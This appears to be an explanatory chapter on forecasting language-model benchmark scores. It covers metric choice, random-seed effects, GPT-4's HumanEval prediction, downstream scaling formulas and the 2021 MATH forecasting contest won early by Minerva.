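To score a multiple-choice question, the researcher starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct option out of everything it could write next, then divides by the total probability of the listed options to get the correct option's share. The option with the largest share counts as the model's answer. An invented question with three options shows what can go wrong. The probabilities in each row add up to less than 1 because the model also gives some probability to other text.

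| | Correct option | Wrong option 1 | Wrong option 2 | Loss on correct option | Share of correct option | Brier score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 2.30 | 50% | 0.38 | right |
| Model Y | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 43% | 0.58 | wrong |
| Model Z | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 43% | 0.49 | right |

Suppose X is a small model and Y a larger one. Y gives the correct option three times the probability that X does, so its loss on that option is much lower, but it gets the question wrong because the probability of one wrong option has grown even faster. A third model, Z, has the same loss on the correct option as Y but gets the question right because its remaining probability is split evenly among the wrong options. A forecaster who predicted this loss perfectly could not tell Y from Z. The Brier score does not help, since it also gets worse from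 X to Y.

Schaeffer and colleagues took models from five families and measured how closely their scores on each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct option. Only about 40% did when the score was the correct option's share of the total probability given to the listed options. Accuracy followed compute even less closely. The Brier score, which is calculated from these shares, was about as hard to predict as the correct option's share.

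Averaging over thousands of questions removes some noise, but the average probability of the correct option still doesn't determine average accuracy, which depends on how often some wrong option is more probable than the correct one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, which gives some hope for such forecasts. But among questions with the same probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and they left open whether anyone can extrapolate these trends accurately.

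These results are less informative about MMLU than about easier tests. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and Du and colleagues note that even the largest model in Pythia, one of the five families, did not beat chance on MMLU. When models are all guessing, their accuracy will not follow compute closely, whatever probability they give the wrong options. The explanation is convincing because the same loss of predictability appears on other benchmarks.

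The two 2024 papers measured different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Du and colleagues found that loss predicts whole-benchmark scores well within one family of models and over a range they had already observed. Schaeffer and colleagues, who found scores hard to predict, examined how well the score on single questions follows compute.

### The same model trained many times

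Researchers usually train one model at each size because training is expensive. When they plot scores against size, they assume that each score is typical of its size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues tested this assumption in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (preprint, revised February 2026). They trained the same model many times, each time with a different random seed, the number that sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training data.

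Their main experiment used small networks that learn addition from scratch. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers, so a network could succeed only if it had learned a method that works for longer numbers. To make this possible, the researchers had the networks write the answer from the last digit to the first and added markers that show which digits belong together. They trained 200 networks at each size, varying width and depth separately.

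At many sizes, the networks formed two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. Networks that differed only in their seed could land in either. The most common result jumped sharply at a certain size, much as a single model's score does on an emergent task. But the share of runs that reached at least 20% accuracy rose gradually over the same range of sizes, and so did the average accuracy of those runs.

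The one real discontinuity was the sudden appearance of successful runs when the depth reached three layers or the width reached two attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text). The smallest networks all failed. Zhao and colleagues take this threshold to be the minimum capacity for the task. It was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have put it too high.

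A second task, counting upwards from one number to another, was run with 250 seeds per size and shows that single runs can be very misleading. Performance rose abruptly with size for one seed and in nearly a straight line for another. Using the same seed at every size does not make the runs comparable, because a seed produces unrelated starting values in networks of different sizes. Each curve is effectively a series of separate draws, and it jumps where one draw comes from the failing cluster and the next from the successful one.

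Exact match could have created the two clusters by itself. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced it with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in each answer, averaged over the test problems. The addition networks still formed two clusters.

They could not afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they imitated reruns with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They took the finished models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. They report 80 such restarts for each mixture. (The appendix gives only 20 for the larger model.)

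When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to 0%. At 10% the models split into a cluster near 0% and a cluster at 25% or more, and above 20% they all scored at about chance or better. The larger model had no cluster near 0%, even when MMLU questions made up only 10% of the mixture. The loss on the correct answers also split at 10%. Zhao and colleagues checked this split with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the nearest one with a single peak, and found a p-value below 0.001. The ordinary training loss of the same 80 models had a single smooth peak, so its distribution didn't show that the models would split into two groups on MMLU.

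The MMLU experiment is a weaker test than it appears. The lower cluster scores far below chance because those models do not answer in the required format, and the upper cluster begins at chance. The gap between them mostly reflects whether a model gives a letter at all, whereas the Gopher jump went from just above chance to 60%. Under the original scoring rule, which compares only the four letters, a model that had not learned the format would still get about 25%.

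The reruns are also only partly independent, because every restart keeps most of the same trained model. The gradual rise in the chance of success, the most useful result for forecasting, comes from the small synthetic tasks, and on MMLU there are only a few mixtures to compare. The experiments make it likely that luck affects when a model passes a threshold of this kind, but they do not measure how large the effect is in a model the size of Gopher.

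### Why there might be a threshold

Michaud and colleagues' theory that models learn discrete pieces of knowledge in order of usefulness offers a simple explanation for a threshold in the loss. In their theory, the loss depends only on how many pieces a model has learned, so two models with the same loss have the same pieces, even if one is larger and the other trained for longer. If a benchmark requires the thousandth piece, every model will score at chance until it learns that piece, and all models will learn it at the same loss. Du and colleagues found this pattern. The theory also fits Lieberum and colleagues' suggestion that models learn the multiple-choice format late because it is rare in training text.

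The theory fits the results on random seeds less well. If models always learn the pieces in the same order, models of the same size and training should either all have a given piece or all lack it. Zhao and colleagues propose that abilities compete for limited room in a small model, and that the starting values and the order of the data influence which ones it learns. Larger models have room for more abilities, so fewer runs lack a given one. The theory could fit both findings if the order were partly random, but the loss would then give only the chance that a model has a certain piece.

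Wu and Lo instead attribute the flat stretch before the jump to opposing trends on easy and hard questions. They sorted 14,042 MMLU questions into ten groups by how well models below the threshold had done on them. On the hardest questions, performance got worse with training compute at first and then improved. On the easiest, it improved, got worse, and then improved again. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancel, so the overall score stays flat. The score rises sharply when performance on the easy questions starts improving again.

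They suggest that the hard questions contain traps that only a somewhat capable model falls into. In one question, the model must pick the direction and conditions in which heat does *not* flow under the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is "from cold to hot without external energy". Smaller models gave it an average probability of only 0.18, the lowest of the four options. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the "not" in the question. The example isn't a perfect fit, since they also gave 0.29 to another wrong option.

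The sorting may also produce some of the pattern. If small models share an answering bias that gives the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, the former will end up in the easy group and the latter in the hard group. When larger models lose the bias, performance will fall in the easy group and rise in the hard group, even with no change in the models' knowledge. Wu and Lo caution that some tasks with a sudden rise may not show the two trends.

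Still, Wu and Lo's account leads to a forecasting method, which the other explanations mostly do not. Using only models below the threshold, they fit one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, then extend both, average them and convert the result into accuracy. On MMLU this anticipated the rise, while an S-shaped curve fitted to the overall accuracy of the same models did not. However, the test was retrospective. Wu and Lo located the threshold by eye using the later results, and they chose the shapes of their curves, including a fifth-degree polynomial for the easy questions, because they already knew what pattern to expect. Polynomials of that degree can swing wildly outside the data, so the method needs to be tested on a jump that has not happened yet.

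### Forecasting with a threshold or a set of runs

Once a laboratory has seen scores leave chance at a certain loss, it can work out what size of model will get there. With the amount of training data fixed, the data term in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues becomes part of the floor, which leaves the form that Du and colleagues use:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

where L∞ is that floor and N₀ is a fitted constant. If the threshold is a loss of η, a model passes it when

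N ≥ N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Suppose L∞ is 1.80, α is 0.34 and a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.40. To reach a threshold of 2.20, the avoidable part of the loss has to shrink from 0.60 to 0.40, which takes 1.5^(1/0.34), or about 3.3, times as many parameters. If the threshold is really 2.25, the model needs only 2.3 billion parameters, and if it is 2.15, it needs 4.9 billion. Misreading the threshold on a graph by 0.05 can therefore change the forecast size by almost half.

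The forecast works only for the laboratory's own models. Loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 in Du and colleagues' experiments does not correspond to 2.2 elsewhere. The forecast also does not help with an ability that has not appeared yet. The MMLU scores of the 28 smaller models did not show where the rise would come, and Du and colleagues say there is no guarantee of further thresholds at larger scales. The best early signs come from changing the test rather than the metric, for instance by scoring the text of the answers, as Lieberum and colleagues did, or by fine-tuning small models on the task. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Snell and others which found that fine-tuning can bring out such abilities in smaller models.

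Results from many seeds let a forecaster estimate the probability that one planned run will succeed. Suppose 24 of 80 runs at some size succeed and score 45% on average, while the other 56 stay at 25%. The chance of success is about 30%, plus or minus roughly ten percentage points. The average score across all runs is 31%, but that predicts the next run poorly, because it will probably score close to either 25% or 45%. A forecaster should give both scores and the chance of each.

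Estimating that chance for a very large model is hard because no laboratory will train one 80 times. On synthetic addition, the success rate rises gradually with model size, which suggests that a forecaster could measure it at several small sizes and extrapolate to a larger one, provided that the small models are already above the minimum capacity. Below that capacity every run fails, so the success rate is flat and no more useful for forecasting than the scores of the smallest Gopher models.

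## HumanEval: a coding score predicted before training

A laboratory can forecast a score much more easily if its small models already solve some of the problems. OpenAI's small models could already solve some of HumanEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model can write Python functions. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on part of HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered the predictions before GPT-4's training ended, using only information it had before that training began.

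OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's final loss, using even smaller models. It fitted a power law with a floor to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training started, without looking at partial results. The prediction was accurate, but by 2023 that was roughly what people expected of a laboratory with careful training methods, so the coding forecast was more unusual.

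### The mean log pass rate

The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that produce a working program. OpenAI did not extrapolate the average pass rate. It fitted this formula instead:

−mean[log(pass rate)] = α / C^k

Here C is training compute, the mean covers a chosen set of problems, and α and k are positive constants. The left side is zero for a model that always succeeds and grows as pass rates fall, so it works like a loss, with solved problems in place of correct tokens.

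Suppose each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this quantity by 0.75, and the largest of the small models has a value of 1.80. A model with a thousand times the compute is three tenfold steps away, so its forecast value is 1.80 × 0.75³, or 0.76. Undoing the logarithm gives typical pass rates of 17% for the small model and 47% for the large one. With a multiplier of 0.80 instead of 0.75, the large model's forecast pass rate would be 40%.

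The logarithm makes early progress visible. Raising the pass rate on one problem from 0.1% to 1% lowers −log(pass rate) by 2.30, the same amount as raising it from 10% to 100%. In an ordinary average over 100 problems, the first rise would add less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Small models that nearly always fail can therefore still provide useful measurements. The probabilities of correct digits could have provided similar measurements for GPT-3's addition.

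Averaging over problems smooths the curve further. OpenAI notes that performance on a single HumanEval problem sometimes gets worse as models grow, but the average can still improve steadily if most problems get easier and the exceptions occur at different model sizes. Averaging also partly cancels chance errors in the estimated pass rates.

However, the mean log pass rate does not determine the average pass rate, which is the score people usually quote. A model that solves each of two problems 10% of the time has an average pass rate of 10%. A model that solves one problem 1% of the time and the other every time has the same mean log pass rate, but its average is 50.5%. Grouping problems by difficulty, as OpenAI did, reduces this ambiguity because the pass rates within a group are more alike.

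### The problems left out

If a model never solves a problem, its pass rate is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity, so one such problem would make the average minus infinity too. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them.

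OpenAI published a graph for one group, the third easiest, on which the prediction was very accurate. It reported that predictions for the other five were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems, which it did not explain. This may be because the formula, unlike the one OpenAI used for the loss, has no floor, so it predicts near-perfect results on easy problems even if a model keeps making occasional mistakes.

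The forecast excluded the hardest problems, which limits its use for predicting sudden abilities. OpenAI suggested that the same relationship holds for every problem in HumanEval, but could not check this on problems that its small models never solved. The result is good evidence that progress can be predictable once small models succeed occasionally, but not that anyone can predict when a previously impossible problem will become solvable. OpenAI also didn't publish a forecast of GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which was 67.0%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5.

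### Tasks on which larger models do worse

On some tasks, the score on a whole benchmark falls as models grow and their loss improves, which researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks. The contest received 99 submissions, and 11 won prizes. Entrants had to show results on GPT-3 models, so the organisers also tested the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to check that the results were not specific to GPT-3.

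One winning task, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a person was right to take a bet. Taking a bet with a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $5 is a good decision, even if the person loses. But in all the solved examples in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose, so a model can get them right by looking only at the outcome. If larger models are better at picking up this misleading pattern, they will do worse on the final question.

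McKenzie and colleagues suggest three other causes of inverse scaling. A larger model may rely more on memorised text, and so correct a typo when asked to repeat a sentence exactly. It may also copy faulty reasoning from its training text, or solve an easier task that resembles the real one.

A forecaster cannot simply extend the decline, either. OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the downward trend on Hindsight Neglect, and cited this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. Google's PaLM models showed similar recoveries on several other winning tasks. On a task that tests whether models ignore instructions inserted into their input, performance improved at first and then got worse. The contest shows that such reversals happen, but not how common they are, because the entrants were looking for failures.

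### Fitting whole benchmarks to compute

In December 2025, a group at Apple used a similar formula to forecast scores on whole benchmarks. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted

−log Q = A / C^a

where Q is the score as a fraction, C is training compute, and A and a are positive constants for each benchmark. OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates, whereas this formula takes the logarithm of the average score. One unsolved problem therefore does no harm, and the forecast is for the score that people actually report. As compute grows, the predicted score stays low at first, then rises and finally levels off near 100%.

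Krajewski and colleagues did 130 training runs with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested the models on 12 benchmarks, including HumanEval. In the main test, they fitted the formula to runs that used less compute and predicted the scores of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much. The average error was about 2 percentage points, with 1.7 points on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

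Suppose two models score 20% at compute C and 40% at 10C, on a benchmark where guessing scores zero. The values of −log Q are 1.61 and 0.92, so ten times the compute multiplies −log Q by 0.57. Another tenfold increase would lower it to 0.52, which gives a predicted score of 59% at 100C. If the second model had scored 37% instead of 40%, the multiplier would be 0.62 and the prediction 54%. A three-point change in one score therefore changes the forecast by five points. On a test of 500 questions, a three-point difference could easily be chance, so it is better to fit many runs than two.

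Multiple-choice benchmarks need an adjustment because guessing earns points. Krajewski and colleagues rescaled their scores so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

Q′ = (Q − chance) / (1 − chance)

On a test with four options per question, a score of 26% becomes an adjusted score of 1.3%, and 27% becomes 2.7%. This one-point difference changes the logarithm as much as a rise from 30% to 60% in the adjusted score. A model that happens to score slightly below 25% gets a negative adjusted score, which has no logarithm. Runs near chance would therefore add a lot of noise, and Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs at least five points above chance.

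This exclusion is reasonable, but because of it the method can't predict when scores on a benchmark will rise above chance. Under the same rule, a forecaster of Gopher's MMLU scores would have had to discard every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters, leaving little or no data from which to predict the jump. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation becomes reliable only above some amount of compute, and that this amount differs between benchmarks.

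### Direct and two-stage forecasts

Many earlier researchers forecast scores in two stages. They predicted a loss from compute, often the loss on the correct answers, and then used a second curve to convert it into a score. Loss changes predictably with compute, but any error in predicting it carries over into the score. When Krajewski and colleagues compared the approaches on their own runs, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with more than 4 for the two-stage methods.

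A close fit to past data didn't guarantee a good forecast. On ARC Challenge, the set of science questions, one two-stage curve matched the smaller runs better than a direct formula did but failed to predict the larger ones. The exact form of the direct formula seems to matter less. A version that lets the trend bend at one point had lower errors on 6 of the 12 benchmarks but a slightly higher average error, at 2.5 points. We should probably treat −log Q = A / C^a as a convenient curve rather than a law. Krajewski and colleagues say they can't explain why it works.

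### Tasks with no reliable trend

The main evidence against such forecasts is the 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues, in which only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) scaled predictably. They used a fairly strict standard, calling a task predictable if its scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They counted tasks with an S-shaped rise as irregular because such curves are hard to extrapolate, but Apple's formula also produces an S-shaped curve and might fit some of them.

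Their other finding, which is harder to explain away, came from comparing ten tasks that two research groups had both used: the same task could show quite different trends. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one group's results but improved smoothly in the other's. The groups had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. A forecaster who trusted one group's curve would have been wrong about the other group's models.

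Some of these differences come from measurement problems that better practice could fix. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The other group found a trend using models that covered a wider range. Lourie and colleagues left a test of social reasoning out of their analysis because one version of the software contained incorrect answers. Such problems still matter to a forecaster who has to rely on published scores.

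The text used to measure the loss can also change the conclusion. On one question-answering task, models trained on one collection of web text looked better or worse than models trained on another, depending on whether the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages or on code. A two-stage forecast has to start from one of these losses, and it is not obvious which one to use.

### Testing forecasts on models that already exist

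A backtest shows how far a method can extrapolate by hiding a known result and predicting it from models trained with less compute. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues ran one in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (September 2025), using Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They tried to predict the largest fully trained model's results on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems.

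On GSM8K, forecasts from compute were useful when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. Even the better forecasts had an error of about 10% in the negative log of the pass rate. If the true pass rate were 5%, that error would give a prediction of 3.7% or 6.7%.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting scores from the probability that a model gives to a correct written solution. The constants in their formula were stable when fitted to models that used about five orders of magnitude less compute than the target, which looks promising for long-range forecasts. However, its predictions were about as accurate overall as those from compute, and on MATH one of its constants was stable over only two orders of magnitude. To use the formula, a forecaster would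 also have to predict the solution's probability for a model that does not exist yet.

Their fit for GSM8K illustrates how closely a curve depends on the models used to fit it. When each model gets few attempts per problem, the formula includes a floor of about 2 in the negative log pass rate, which implies that even unlimited compute would raise the pass rate to only about 14%. This is not a limit on language models in general, since GPT-4 had already scored 92% in 2023, helped by written reasoning and by training on some of the benchmark's practice problems. The 14% ceiling may reflect Pythia's training recipe, or it may be a bad extrapolation.

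### Forecasting from individual tokens

Average loss discards a lot of information, and two groups tried to recover some of it in 2026. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast the rest of a training run from its first 20%. The network receives the benchmark scores so far and the model's probabilities for 256,000 individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves based on average loss, even though those curves used the true future loss.

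Hu and colleagues attribute about 90% of this improvement to the flexible network and the record of earlier scores, and about 10% to the token probabilities. The network also estimates its own uncertainty, which few of the other methods do. Its ranges were meant to contain 80% of the results and contained 77.6%. But it forecasts a run that is already under way, and Hu and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice tasks, not on tasks like HumanEval.

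Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, examine a model's token predictions on solutions written by experts or strong models. For example, they check whether each token in the expert's solution is among the model's five most probable tokens at that point. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give high probability to many of the right steps, so these proxy metrics can improve before the score does.

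Patel and colleagues tested the idea on one training run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Using results from the first 80,000 steps, they fitted curves that convert a proxy metric into a benchmark score, then checked them at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The typical error was 2.4 points, against 5.9 for curves based on loss and 5.5 for curves based on compute. The proxy metrics were best on only five of the ten benchmarks, so their advantage comes partly from avoiding very large errors. A forecaster also needs to predict the proxy metric itself, which Patel and colleagues did separately over about a fourfold increase in compute. They have not shown that the method can predict large models' scores from small models' results.

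### Why the optimistic and sceptical results can both hold

The groups tested models on different tasks, controlled different parts of training and extrapolated over very different distances. Only OpenAI made its forecast before the result existed.

| Forecast | Largest extrapolation in compute | Tasks | Data used for the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | at least 1,000 times | HumanEval without the 15 hardest problems | smaller models trained in the same way |
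| Krajewski and colleagues | 6.7 times | 12 benchmarks | smaller runs at least 5 points above chance |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | useful to about 100 times | samples of GSM8K and MATH | cheaper Pythia models |
| Hu and colleagues | 5 times | 66 multiple-choice tasks | first 20% of the same run |
| Patel and colleagues | about 18 times | 10 multiple-choice benchmarks | early part of the same run |

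Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how consistently the models were trained. OpenAI and Apple each trained their own models by consistent methods, while the 2025 study of 46 tasks used models trained on several collections of text. A curve that works for one mixture of training data can be useless for another. When Krajewski and colleagues switched to a collection of general web text, scores on code and mathematics fell to chance, though eight other benchmarks still followed the formula.

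Small models also need careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues (2026) found that only 7.9% of training settings came close to the best possible loss for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. A laboratory that tunes its small models badly will underestimate them and may see a false bend in the trend. This could make scores look less predictable than they are, although good tuning would not remove the loss thresholds and seed effects found on MMLU.

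The choice of tasks also matters. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, none of the 46 tasks required a model to write an answer, so the sceptical result does not directly cover HumanEval. A pass rate over many attempts also changes gradually, and it does not depend on the probabilities of listed wrong options, the factor that made multiple-choice scores hard to predict. But the optimistic results exclude the problems or runs where models almost never succeed.

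A forecast error of a few points is therefore plausible when a laboratory has its own well-tuned models, those models already beat chance on the benchmark, and the forecast covers a modest increase in compute. OpenAI's forecast across a thousandfold increase in compute shows that longer extrapolations can work, but it is one case on selected problems. For an unfamiliar task with scores from other people's models, the 39% figure is a better starting point than Apple's two-point error.

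### What outsiders can predict

Outsiders rarely have the data these methods need. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training compute or dataset, so nobody else could have repeated its forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues used Pythia because it was the only public model family they knew of with enough models and partly trained copies across a wide range of compute. Outside forecasters usually have to compare finished models from different developers, as the case on time horizons and capability indices describes.

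Forecasts based on small training runs may also miss later improvements. Apple's forecasts cover models that have finished their initial training on text, and Krajewski and colleagues warn that further training, such as fine-tuning on instructions, can change the scores. Methods for using a finished model can matter just as much. GPT-3.5 combined with a separate method called CodeT had already reached 65.8% on HumanEval before GPT-4 scored 67.0%, so even a perfect forecast of GPT-4's score would not have shown when the first system would pass 65%.

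## MATH: a score that arrived years before the forecasts

Forecasters outside the laboratories usually have to predict the best score anyone will publish by a certain date. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, opened a contest with questions of this kind. One was about MATH, a benchmark his research group had released earlier that year. The best published score was about four times the forecast.

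MATH contains about 12,000 problems in middle school and high school mathematics, many of them from competitions. In one, the solver must find where the line that is parallel to y = 4x + 6 and passes through (5, 10) crosses the y-axis. The answer is −10. The problems are not multiple choice, so guessing rarely works. When the contest opened, the best score was 6.9%, from a version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Steinhardt estimated that experts would score roughly 90% and thought most people would score below 50%.

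The researchers who built MATH noticed that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. They were right, but those algorithms arrived within about a year.

### The contest and its first results

Steinhardt ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people took part, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each of four benchmarks. They had to give a probability distribution for the best score by any system as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The table compares their central forecasts for 2022 with the results.

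| Benchmark | Task | Forecast | Result | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 | recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

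Both vision results fell within the range that the crowd considered plausible, but the MATH and MMLU results fell outside its 90% intervals. On MATH, the crowd had expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so the score arrived about three years early. Steinhardt had found even that predicted pace surprisingly fast.

Some participants blamed the platform, because on some questions Hypermind capped the standard deviation of a forecast, so a very uncertain forecaster could not enter a wide enough distribution. Eli Lifland, who had published his own predictions, thought there was a 40% chance that a more flexible interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. He did not think it would have helped much on MATH, where he had not used the widest distribution available. He thought there was a 90% chance that the MATH result of 50.3% would still have been above his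 95th percentile.

A separate forecast supports his view. Steinhardt paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026, using software without the cap. The score reached in 2022 was at roughly the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, so even skilled forecasters with better pay and a better interface had not expected such a fast rise.

### How Minerva reached 50.3%

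Google published the winning result on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, Minerva. The team made it by training PaLM further on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages with mathematical content. They processed the web pages to keep the formulas intact.

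To test Minerva, the team put four problems with worked solutions in the prompt. The model wrote out its working before giving an answer, without a calculator or other tools. For the best score, the team also used majority voting, which means generating many solutions to each problem and submitting the most common final answer. The largest model produced 64 solutions per problem and the smaller ones 256.

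| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the largest model, the technical training added about 25 points and voting another 17. The comparison does not show how much the step-by-step working contributed. The smallest Minerva beat a PaLM model with more than 60 times as many parameters, so size mattered less than the training text.

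Voting helps because wrong answers tend to differ. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 40% of its attempts and spreads the rest over dozens of wrong answers. A single attempt will probably fail, but the most common answer among 64 attempts will almost certainly be right. If half of the attempts instead made the same mistake, voting would usually choose the wrong answer. The method depends on how a model's errors are distributed, which an accuracy score does not measure.

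The team checked whether Minerva had memorised the problems. They searched the mathematical web pages for 100 problems that the model answered with high agreement and found none of them. They also changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems, and accuracy showed no clear tendency to fall. The scoring was slightly generous because it checked only the final answer. After reading solutions from the 62-billion-parameter model, the researchers estimated that about 8% of its correct answers came from faulty or incomplete reasoning, which is far too few to explain the jump.

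### What a trend line could have contained

Extrapolating from model size would have missed most of the rise. Suppose a forecaster had fitted a curve to the scores of the two smaller PaLM models, with the negative logarithm of the score following a power law in the number of parameters. Krajewski and colleagues later used this kind of formula with compute in place of parameters. The curve predicts about 10% for the largest PaLM, which scored 8.8%. A model would need thousands of times as many parameters as PaLM to reach 50% on the same curve. Nobody had these scores in 2021, but they suggest that the crowd's 12.7% was a reasonable forecast of the score that scale alone would produce.

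Forecasters had some reason to expect a gain from technical training, because models trained on code and mathematics had already done well on related tasks. The other two methods were harder to anticipate. The contest closed at the end of September 2021, and Lewkowycz and colleagues credit majority voting and the usual form of step-by-step prompting to papers from 2022. However, a related method for writing out intermediate steps dates from 2021.

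A forecaster could still have allowed for methods that nobody had invented yet by looking at how scores on other benchmarks changed soon after their release. One commentator later pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. One such case is not enough to estimate how often jumps occur, but a collection of them would give a base rate. With that base rate, even a forecaster whose best guess was still below 20% could have justified a small but real chance of a very high score on MATH.

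The score's recorded date depended on when Google published its paper. The best previously published score was 6.9%, so if the paper had come out a day later, the crowd's forecast would have been almost six points too high instead of 38 points too low. Google's researchers also tested OpenAI's publicly available davinci-002 model and got 19.1%. Models could therefore already score higher than the crowd expected, but no published result showed this until Google ran the tests.

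A forecast with a single peak suits this situation poorly. A better forecast would have had a tall peak at low scores, to cover a year of ordinary progress, and a smaller one somewhere between 30% and 60%, in case a well-funded group combined several improvements. Lifland similarly said he would have given more weight to high scores if he could have combined several distributions.

### The second round

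The forecasts for June 2023 were much better. By then the best MATH score was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, from GPT-4. Steinhardt had entered his own forecasts in July 2022, soon after the Minerva result. The MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th.

The crowd on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, had made similar but slightly higher predictions on the same date, and Steinhardt thought it did a little better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters had until mid-August, a month longer. Their fairly narrow range for MATH contained the result, but the MMLU result fell far outside their range. In July 2022 their median for MMLU was only 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining the strengths of Minerva and Chinchilla alone would give 74.2%.

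Steinhardt had also written down his reasons, so he could check whether he had been right by luck. Before the results, he could easily imagine a gain of 14 points on MATH from better voting, more training data and better step-by-step prompting. Afterwards, he attributed about 11 points of the actual rise to GPT-4 being larger and better trained, and about 8 to further training on correct step-by-step solutions. He had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data. His forecast was good partly because omissions like this one roughly offset expected gains that did not happen.

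The rules also affected the result. The same OpenAI team had a method for choosing among solutions that scored about 10 points higher than majority voting, but it relied on training data that the contest did not allow. A few weeks after the deadline, another group reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a tool for running code. Forecasters disagreed about whether that result would have counted, because one version of the Metaculus question excluded calculators and another did not mention them.

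The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 169 people to forecast MATH and MMLU scores for 2024 and 2030. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above the score Minerva had just reached. Many of them had probably not heard of Minerva, and they raised their forecasts later. In 2023 Steinhardt provisionally ranked Metaculus and himself above the experts, followed by the superforecasters and then Hypermind.

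The final results confirmed that the experts had done better than the superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the two groups had given these probabilities to the outcomes that occurred:

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

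Both groups were even more surprised by an AI system's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a milestone covered in a later case.

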